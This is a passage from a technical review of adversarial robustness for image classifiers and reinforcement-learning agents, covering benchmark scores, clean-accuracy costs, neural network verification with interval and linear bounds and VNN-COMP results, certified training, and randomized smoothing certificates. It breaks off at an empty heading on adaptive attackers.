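The match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau could therefore be a coincidence. The two figures also measure different things, since the 90.46% comes from people looking at images made to fool a particular network, while the plateau is for hypothetical networks with unlimited training.

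Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. This correction favours their network, because they looked for invalid images only among its failures. The removed images may also have valid adversarial examples. AutoAttack stops at its first success on each image, so it could miss a different perturbation that fools the network but leaves the object recognisable. A fair correction would need an attack that searches only for changes that preserve the label, and nobody has a reliable automatic test for whether a change does so.

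### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Robust classifiers usually make more mistakes on ordinary images than ordinary classifiers do. Papers rarely show how many more, because they compare robust models with each other. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points. The last column includes only models for which he found a published figure for exactly the same architecture.

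| Test | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Below best ordinary model | Below same or similar architecture | Below same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model exaggerates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, since the best ordinary models often have better architectures and far more training data. Bunzel tried to exclude models with extra data, but the best accuracy was the same with and without them on every dataset, so the labels he relied on probably omit some pretraining. Matching architectures is fairer, though 94 of the 184 matches use a related network rather than the same one. For example, he compares the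 WideResNet-70-16 with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8.

Comparing two models with the same architecture doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because they may have trained on different data. Wang and colleagues' robust WideResNet-28-10 has a clean accuracy of 92.44%. That is 2.3 points below the 94.78% of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench, and 3.6 points below Bunzel's reference figure of 96.0%. The robust network trained with 20 million synthetic images. An ordinary network trained on the same images might score higher than either reference, so adversarial training could reduce clean accuracy by more than either gap.

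These averages also include many old models. The ten CIFAR-10 models with the highest ℓ∞ AutoAttack scores average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.14% for Mądry and colleagues' network. The worst case, 54.8 points below the best ordinary model, is a small network trained to make its robustness easier to prove. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack score and so names MeanSparse the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, but it ranks second by best known robust accuracy, at 73.10%.

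Combining an ordinary network with a robust one can recover much of the lost clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the top-ranked network has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. MixedNUTS, Bai and colleagues' (2024) combination of two networks, has 83.08% and 41.80% on RobustBench. Its clean accuracy is about eight points higher, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower.

### Do robust models see more as people do?

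Small perturbations rarely fool people, so a classifier that resists them might work more like human vision. The images that fooled both Bartoldson and colleagues' network and their human participants support this idea, but two larger studies support it less.

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 ImageNet models on 105 benchmarks from the Brain-Score library. Some benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from visual areas of the brain, and others compare its answers with people's. A third group measures performance on tasks such as recognising distorted pictures. They then ran AutoAttack on the models at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, which they kept small so that ordinary models would still differ in robust accuracy.

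At the smallest budget, average similarity to brain recordings explained 9% of the variation in robust accuracy, average similarity to human behaviour 6%, and average task performance 19%. At 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget, none of the three had a statistically significant relationship with robustness.

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. Models were more robust if they responded to textures as a particular visual area does, or if they classified objects by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Hoak and colleagues suggest training models to do well on such benchmarks. But 105 benchmarks at three perturbation budgets give 315 correlations, of which about 16 would reach 5% significance by chance. The sample also mixed adversarially trained models with ordinary ones, so adversarial training may have produced both the robustness and the human-like responses.

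Reznik and colleagues tested adversarially trained models against human judgements. They searched for images on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, such as an image that one model labelled "lion" and another labelled "race car". They searched among the outputs of an image generator so that the pictures would contain object-like forms instead of noise. This produced 1,008 images, three for each combination of six model pairs and 56 ordered class pairs. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

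Each model agreed with people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images designed to target it, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. Each image sets two models against each other, and a person who picks one of the two labels agrees with exactly one of them. The average over all four models therefore has to be 50%, so the gap is less striking than it looks. The experiment does rule out that any of the four models classifies these images as people do. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, such a model would have agreed with people about 86% of the time.

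A second comparison avoids this problem. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench, which had not been used to make the images, on the same set. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with participants significantly more often, although 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

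The images were generated to make robust classifiers disagree, so the 14-point gap probably overstates their disagreement on ordinary photographs. The gap is also consistent with the models' benchmark scores, because adversarial training at 4/255 teaches a model to keep its answer the same only for images within a small distance of each training photograph, and most of the generated images are much farther away than that.

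## Proving a lower bound by analysing the network

The leaderboard scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy. To get a lower bound, a verifier computes a range guaranteed to contain every output the attacker can cause, and certifies the image if every output in that range gives the right label. For a ten-class image classifier, it computes a lower bound on the right class's lead over each of the nine other classes, and all nine bounds must be above zero.

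### Interval bounds

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is small enough to verify by hand:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-0.8),\qquad y=h_2-h_1+0.1$$

The class is positive if y is above 0. Both inputs are 0.5, which gives h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0.2 and y = 0.3. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.1, so each can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a range for every value through the network, one layer at a time. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes each range by its centre μ and its radius r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

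$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| means that every weight counts as positive. For x₁ − x₂, the centre is 0 and the radius is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the range is −0.2 to 0.2. For x₁ + x₂ − 0.8, the range is 0 to 0.4. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each range gives 0 to 0.2 for h₁ and 0 to 0.4 for h₂. The lowest possible y is then 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1. This is below zero, so the verifier has proved nothing.

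The input is in fact safe. The interval calculation combined the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, but no single input produces both, because h₁ is 0.2 only when x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and h₂ is 0 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 0.4. The true minimum of y is 0.1, so the interval bound is too low by 0.2. Researchers call a bound loose when it is far from the true value. Bounds usually get looser with depth because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

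### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, reduces the looseness by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, which preserves some of the connection between units that share inputs. A ReLU whose input a is always positive or always negative is already a straight line, so it needs no approximation. In the example, x₁ + x₂ − 0.8 never falls below zero, and h₂ is therefore exactly x₁ + x₂ − 0.8. The other unit is unstable, meaning that its input can have either sign. For an unstable unit whose input ranges from l to u,

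$$\alpha a\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(a)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, the upper line for h₁ is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. CROWN works backwards from the output and replaces each unit with whichever line gives a valid bound. Since y subtracts h₁, a lower bound on y needs the upper line:

$$y\;\ge\;(x_1+x_2-0.8)-0.5(x_1-x_2)-0.1+0.1\;=\;0.5x_1+1.5x_2-0.8$$

This is smallest when both inputs are 0.4, where it equals 0. The bound has risen from −0.1 to 0, but the class is positive only if y is above 0, so there is still no proof. The remaining error comes from the upper line. When both inputs are 0.4, h₁ is 0, but the line allows it to be 0.1.

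A later version, α-CROWN, tunes the slope α of each lower line by gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as possible. This often helps in larger networks, but it can't help here because the proof uses only the upper line, whose slope is fixed.

### Branch and bound

To remove the error, the verifier can split the problem by the sign of x₁ − x₂, so that h₁ is a straight line in each half:

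- If x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, h₁ is exactly x₁ − x₂. Then y = 2x₂ − 0.7, which is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, h₁ is 0. Then y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, which is also at least 0.1.

Every allowed input falls into one of these cases, which proves the input safe. The split works only because the linear expressions let x₁ cancel in the first case. With plain intervals, the first case would still give −0.1.

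The same procedure for a large network is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound, stops if it is above zero, and otherwise splits an unstable unit and tries again on both halves. It also searches for real adversarial examples as it runs. β-CROWN tightens the bounds within each half by including the condition that defines the half (here, x₁ ≥ x₂) in the calculation, with a weight β that it tunes. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques and runs many subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

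Each further round of splitting can double the number of subproblems, so the verifier needs tight bounds to close most branches early.

A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the square of allowed inputs in the example into four smaller squares, plain intervals give y a lower bound of 0. Cutting it into nine raises the bound to 0.033, which completes the proof. Splitting inputs suits networks with a handful of inputs, but halving the range of every value in a CIFAR-10 image would give 2^3072 boxes. Verifiers for image networks therefore mostly split ReLU units.

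### What current verifiers can solve

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores nothing if it runs out of time. The organisers then rescale the points so that every benchmark counts equally.

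α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. In the 2025 competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it solved 2,575 tasks in the main track and the runner-up, NeuralSAT, solved 2,437. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second place went to Vibecheck, with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University had built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT came third in both years.

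The 94% overstates how well verification works on image classifiers. Nearly a third of the tasks involve tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights, and the winner solved all of them. Results on other benchmarks varied more:

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Tasks | α,β-CROWN solved | Vibecheck solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 |
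| Residual networks on TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 178 |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 |
| Networks trained for certification | not given | 60 | 38 | 33 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 |

Katz and colleagues checked the collision-avoidance networks in 2017. Some properties took days to check, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every task on the same networks within the 116-second limit.

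The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network, VGG-16, was easy for α,β-CROWN, but some of its tasks let the attacker change only one pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller and were much harder, even at a budget of 1/255. Their attention layers multiply values together and apply functions other than ReLU, and both are harder to bound with straight lines. The benchmark also excluded images that a CROWN-like method could certify and those that PGD could break, so 123 out of 200 is not a certified accuracy.

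Comparing an entry called SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN shows how much branch and bound adds. SuperSimple runs PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It proved 54 of the collision-avoidance properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. On the sentence classifiers, it proved 161 and α,β-CROWN proved 418. On a set of malware classifiers, however, it proved 120 and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so splitting is sometimes almost unnecessary.

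### Why networks need training for certification

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, the tool behind another of the 2026 benchmarks, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its ReLU units are unstable. Certified accuracy therefore depends on a network's weights as well as on the function it computes.

Ordinary training does nothing to keep the bounds tight. Suppose every unit adds up 100 inputs with weights of average size 0.1. Ignoring the ReLUs, each layer multiplies the interval radius by 10, so a pixel change of 8/255, or 0.031, becomes a radius of about 3,100 after five layers. No real image produces values near these extremes, because most of the changes cancel, but an interval calculation can't account for this. Linear bounds are tighter but still become loose in deep networks. Adversarial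 training doesn't fix the problem, because it trains the network only on the individual examples that an attack finds.

Certified training puts the bounds into the training loss. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, define this verified loss as the ordinary loss computed on the lower bounds of the right class's leads over the other classes. If there are three classes and the right one leads the others by 4 and 3 points on an image, the cross-entropy loss is 0.07. If the lower bounds on those leads are only 2 and −1, the verified loss is 1.35, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The true worst-case loss is never below the loss in adversarial training or above the verified loss.

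The main methods differ in how they calculate the verified loss and what they mix it with:

- **IBP training** (Gowal and colleagues, 2018) uses interval bounds. It starts with the ordinary loss and moves gradually to the verified loss while the budget grows to its full size. This originally took hundreds of epochs.
- **CROWN-IBP** (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the final bound, then shifts to intervals alone during training.
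- **SABR** (Müller and colleagues, 2023) finds an adversarial example with PGD and propagates a small box around it instead of the whole set of allowed inputs. The loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, but the network isn't restricted as severely.
- **MTL-IBP** (De Palma and colleagues, 2024) adds the verified loss and the adversarial loss, with a weight that sets the balance between them.

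All four use interval bounds, although linear bounds are tighter. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos call it perhaps surprising that training with such loose bounds gives the best networks. The choice affects only training. A stronger verifier, which uses branch and bound, then calculates the certified accuracy, so the shortcut in SABR can't produce false certificates.

The newer methods improve on the older ones by less than their papers suggest. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained the methods with the same schedules, the same verification and careful tuning. Almost all of them did better than their published results, and the lead of the newer methods shrank considerably. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos object that this comparison picked one setting per method, often one that favoured certified accuracy over clean accuracy. They searched for each method's best trade-offs between the two. SABR generally did best where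 clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. They also found that recent progress had been overstated, especially at larger budgets.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The four most recent networks in the next table come from the 2026 competition report. Kaulen trained them with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network. The last row is the CROWN-IBP network from 2020, as listed on RobustBench. The upper bound for Kaulen's networks counts both the certified images and those that timed out, and the upper bound for the 2020 network is its accuracy under AutoAttack.

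| Network | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Upper bound on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| CROWN-IBP, 2020 | 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.24% | 32.64% |

Kaulen describes the new networks as state of the art. This claim is best read as applying only to ordinary ReLU networks, since papers on some architectures designed to limit how fast the output can change have reported higher certified accuracy at 8/255.

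At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the narrow one, but it may be more robust. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of images for the wide network and 6.58% for the narrow one, and the ranges of possible robust accuracy for the two networks overlap. Ranking networks by certified accuracy therefore partly measures how easy they are to verify.

At 8/255, the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy are almost equal. For the 2020 network, only 40 of the 10,000 images withstood AutoAttack but were not proved robust. A better verifier could therefore raise its certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, and the network does fail on two thirds of the images under attack. Its clean accuracy is less than half that of an ordinary network. Six years of work have raised clean accuracy by 12.5 points and certified accuracy by 3.3.

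The best adversarially trained network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under every known attack, about twice what any of these certified networks could reach at the same budget. It is very likely more robust than they are, but nobody has a comparable lower bound for it. Someone who needs a guarantee still has to accept the certified networks' lower accuracy or use a different kind of proof, such as randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image.

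Verification also takes a lot of computation. Across the four CIFAR-10 networks and two TinyImageNet networks, it reached the time limit on 2,994 of 60,000 images. Those runs alone took about 35 days of computing and left all 2,994 images unresolved.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network's values as exact numbers, but computers round them, and the rounding can depend on the hardware. In 2025, the competition's organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another, so they scored the same answers twice, first requiring each counterexample to break the property exactly and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of answers they counted as wrong rose from 2 to 20 for the tool CORA and from 0 to 19 for the tool NNV.

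Accepting counterexamples within a tolerance makes the task slightly different from the one the verifier solved, so an accepted counterexample can contradict a correct proof. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted a counterexample against a proof only if it broke the property with no tolerance when run on one fixed version of the software. Counterexamples that broke the property only within the tolerance still earned points. Using a fixed version makes the scoring repeatable, but a user with different hardware may still see a different output.

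Rounding matters mainly when the proved margin is tiny. In the two-input example, y stays at least 0.1 above the boundary. Single-precision errors in such a small calculation are around 10^-7, so a margin of 10^-8 would be worthless. Some verifiers account for rounding in their bounds. PyRAT does so when running on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example. Soundness is a property of the method, so software that implements a sound method can still contain mistakes. In the main track in 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked incorrect. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. Without the penalties, NeuralSAT would have placed third.

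These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. The tool Agate had 955 incorrect answers, and its developer says a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. An invalid counterexample is easy to detect by running the network, but the organisers normally discover a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, the false proof earns full points.

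Two of the benchmarks address this. One encodes logic puzzles as networks, 50 with a solution and 50 without, so the right answers are known in advance. The other, SoundnessBench, includes networks with planted counterexamples that attacks such as PGD struggle to find. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed SoundnessBench, and their tool gave its only incorrect answer of the year on it.

The transformer benchmark has no such safeguard. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 tasks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, yet solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks. The claims may be correct, but the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because they had removed most images with adversarial examples. An evaluator should confirm such a result with a second verifier before reporting it as certified accuracy. Eventually, the organisers want every tool to output its proof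 in a form that a separate program can check.

### Changes outside the budget

Even a correct proof covers only the changes in its specification. In the two-input network, the attacker can't change the class within a budget of 0.1, but lowering x₂ from 0.5 to 0.34 gives y = −0.02, which changes the class. Similarly, a proof for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 to an image doesn't cover a rotation or a sticker that changes some pixels by more than that.

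Researchers can also specify other kinds of change, though they may be able to verify only very small ranges. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a classifier for indoor scenes keeps its answer when the camera moves by amounts such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 tasks, proving 93 and finding counterexamples for 6.

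## Proving a lower bound by adding random noise, for classifiers and agents

Verifiers that analyse a network's weights work poorly on large networks. Randomized smoothing needs no access to the weights. It turns any classifier into a new one that labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. The votes give a robustness guarantee for the new classifier.

### Counting votes

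Lecuyer and colleagues proposed smoothing as a provable defence. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the strongest guarantee that the vote alone can support. For an image x, a base classifier f and a noise level σ, they certify as follows:

1. Make 100 copies of the image, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and label them with f. The most common label is the candidate.
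2. Label 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound p on the probability that f gives a noisy copy the candidate label. The chance that the true probability is below p is at most 0.001.
4. If p is not above one half, abstain. Otherwise, certify that the smoothed classifier gives the candidate label to every image within an ℓ2 distance R of x, where

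$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the label "frog". Then p is about 0.90, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64. With only 100 copies, 90 of them labelled "frog", p would be about 0.775 and the radius 0.38, so good certificates need many copies.

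The rule for abstaining is stricter than necessary because it assumes all the other votes could go to a single rival label. If the evaluator also has an upper bound q on every rival's probability, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With σ = 0.5, a label with p = 0.45 whose rivals are all below 0.05 would then get a radius of 0.38 instead of an abstention.

### Why the guarantee holds

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the image. If an attacker changes the image by δ, the cloud moves by δ and keeps its shape. The evaluator knows only that f labels at least a fraction p of the original cloud correctly, so the proof has to hold for the worst f that meets this condition.

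With p = 0.9, that f may mislabel 10% of the original cloud. It does the most damage by mislabelling the points that become relatively more common after the move, and for Gaussian noise these are the points farthest in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the correct label's share of the vote after the move is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

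With σ = 0.5, the boundary is 0.64 from the original image. A change of length 0.3 directly toward the boundary leaves the correct label with 75% of the vote. A change of 0.64 puts the centre of the cloud on the boundary and leaves the correct label with half the vote. With any shorter change, the correct label keeps a majority.

This argument holds for any classifier f. No proof can enlarge the radius without more information about f, because for every longer perturbation, Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier that fits the same vote but changes its answer.

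About one certificate in a thousand may be false, which could add at most about 0.1 percentage points to a certified accuracy. The guarantee also applies to the label that would win with infinitely many noisy copies, while in practice the vote uses a finite number. When Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies per ImageNet image at σ = 0.25, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier was 65% accurate and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't make a wrong label win, but can push the vote close to even and so make the classifier abstain often.

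### The noise level and the ceiling

If all 100,000 copies get the same label, p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, the radius is about 1.9, the largest any image can get from that many copies. Using ten times as many copies would raise this maximum only to about 2.2.

Doubling σ doubles the ceiling, but heavy noise also hides the object in the picture. Cohen and colleagues trained each base classifier on images with the same amount of noise, because a network that has seen only clean photographs labels noisy ones badly. Their ImageNet classifiers had a clean accuracy of 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. An evaluator therefore has to choose σ for the radius of interest. (One of their tables lists a result for radius 2.0 under σ = 0.5, which the ceiling of 1.9 makes impossible. A later paper's listing of the same result, with 44% clean accuracy, points to σ = 1.0.)

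Choosing a different σ for each image breaks the proof, because the attacker's change to the image could also change the σ that the classifier picks. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) is one attempt to avoid using a single noise level for every image.

### What an ℓ2 radius means in ℓ∞

An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.33/255, a third of one brightness level, on the larger ImageNet images. The vote alone can't give a better conversion, because any larger ℓ∞ budget includes some changes with an ℓ2 norm above 0.5.

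Covering the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be 1.6, so the typical noise on a pixel would be larger than the range from black to white.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. If an image has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise by a factor of four, so σ can be four times larger while the image's content stays equally visible. The larger σ allows a larger certified ℓ2 radius, which makes up for a fixed radius meaning less on a bigger image. It doesn't increase the certified ℓ∞ radius, because the ℓ2 length of a given ℓ∞ change also grows by a factor of four.

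### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, Lecuyer and colleagues certified 16% of images, and Cohen and colleagues later certified 49%. Part of that gain came from a tighter proof.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020), by Salman and colleagues, removed the need to train the classifier on noise. A second network, the denoiser, cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The proof still holds because f can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. But the custom denoisers of the time didn't remove noise well enough, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was only 33%.

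Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise. The model takes an image scaled by √α plus noise with variance 1 − α, so they scaled each noisy copy to match and chose α so that σ² = (1 − α)/α. A σ of 0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale is 1.0 on the model's scale from −1 to 1, so α = 0.5. They denoised in a single step instead of the hundreds used to generate images. This took far less computation and also made the classifier more accurate, possibly because later steps only lose information about the original picture.

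*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the photographs that classifiers train on. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at five ℓ2 radii.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| *Denoised Smoothing*, 2020 | 33% | 14% | 6% | n/a | n/a |
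| Yang and colleagues, 2021 | 46.8% | 44.4% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Horváth and colleagues, 2022 | 57.0% | 44.6% | 38.4% | 28.6% | 21.2% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing*, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 0% | 0% |

The last row comes from one noise level, evidently σ = 0.5, so its zeros reflect the ceiling on the radius that a single noise level can certify. The other rows use the best of several noise levels at each radius. The 18-point gain at radius 1.5 is probably real, since chance would be unlikely to produce it even with only 100 test images. The three-point difference at radius 0.5 could be chance if the test set was that small.

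Diffusion denoising helps least at large radii, perhaps partly because Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image, a tenth of what Cohen and colleagues usually used. With 10,000 copies and σ = 1.0, an image gets a certified radius of 3.0 only if at most 3 copies are mislabeled. With 100,000 copies, about 100 can be mislabeled, which is about three times the error rate.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 rose from 43% in 2019 to 65.5%, which Carlini and colleagues reached after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. That result also guarantees 65.5% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255. The best network that Kaulen certified by deterministic verification reached 66.0% at 2/255, a slightly easier test. Its clean accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 91.2% for the smoothed classifier, which had the advantage of pretraining on millions of other images. At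 8/255, the deterministic method very likely certifies higher accuracy than smoothing. It reaches 35.5%, while smoothing would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and the best smoothing result that Carlini and colleagues list at a radius of only 1.0 is 39.8%.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes a much larger claim. For ℓ1 changes of size 3.0 on CIFAR-10, it reports 76.1% certified accuracy, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists, and nearly ten times faster certification. The method replaces much of the voting with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the image. Ordinary smoothing makes no assumption about the network, so the 76.1% is comparable with the older figures only if the proof accounts for the error in that linear approximation.

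### Computation and rounding

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Certification with diffusion models is slower. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, processing 100,000 noisy copies of one image takes two minutes, and certifying the full test set takes two weeks for each noise level.

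Rounding can also invalidate a smoothing certificate, because the rounded sum of a pixel value and its noise can retain information about the original value. A classifier could use this information to tell noisy copies of one image from noisy copies of its neighbour, even though the proof treats the two distributions as overlapping almost completely. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a simple classifier that exploits rounding to get false certificates, and proposes a procedure that stays valid. The classifier must also stay the same between calls, as the paper notes. One that returned one label for its first million calls and another afterwards would pass certification and then fail. Both examples are contrived, but a guarantee that allows any f has to cover them.

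### Certifying an agent's action

A reinforcement-learning agent can add the same noise to its observations. The simplest certificate guarantees that no change to the current observation, up to some size, alters the agent's action at that step. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) computes such certificates for agents with a Q-function, a network that estimates the return from each available action.

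They average the Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and pick the action with the highest average. Q-values are not probabilities, so they rescale them using the lowest and highest values the network produces, V_min and V_max. With a₁ for the best action and a₂ for the runner-up, the certified radius is

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(a_1)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(a_2)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right)$$

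If the two averages are 8 and 5, values range from 0 to 10, and σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.21. With the same averages and σ but a range of −10 to 20, the radius would be only 0.06. Wu and colleagues estimate the range from a sample of states and clip any value outside it.

In Pong, the certified radius rises and falls regularly as the ball travels back and forth, which illustrates the weakness of certifying actions. If the game has no randomness and every action in an episode has a large enough radius, the attacker can't affect the return. But a single uncertified action removes that guarantee, even if it comes while the ball is moving away and the paddle's position hardly matters.

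### Certifying the return

Wu and colleagues also bounded the return itself, in two ways. One is to search through every action that an attacker with a given budget could cause at each step, which they work out from the certified radii. The lowest return found is the bound. It is guaranteed apart from sampling error, but only in games without randomness. The number of paths can also grow exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible actions at each step, 20 steps give about a million paths. Pruning and reusing earlier results keep the search manageable in some games.

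The other way treats the observations of the whole episode as one long input and adds noise to all of it. An attacker who may change each of H observations by up to ε can make a total change of length up to ε√H. If H is 100, ε is 0.01 and σ is 0.1, the total is 0.1, equal to σ. The formula from image classification then guarantees that the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack, because Φ(−1) is 0.16. Over 400 steps, the bound falls to the 2nd percentile.

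Wu and colleagues applied these methods to nine kinds of agent in Pong, Freeway (a road-crossing game), a pole-balancing task and a driving simulation. RadialRL, which trains against a bound on the worst-case loss, produced the agents with the best guarantees in Freeway. A version of Zhang and colleagues' method, which trains the agent to keep its preferred action under small changes, did best in Pong. Guarantees were far stronger in Freeway, where agents tolerated noise with σ up to 1.0, than in Pong, where suitable values of σ were around 0.01 to 0.03.

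In every case, the return under a PGD attack never fell below the certified bound, and for the search method the two were equal over a wide range of budgets. Some agents did equally well under attack but had very different certified returns. This difference may partly reflect how easy the agents are to certify, not just how robust they are.

### Attackers who adapt between steps

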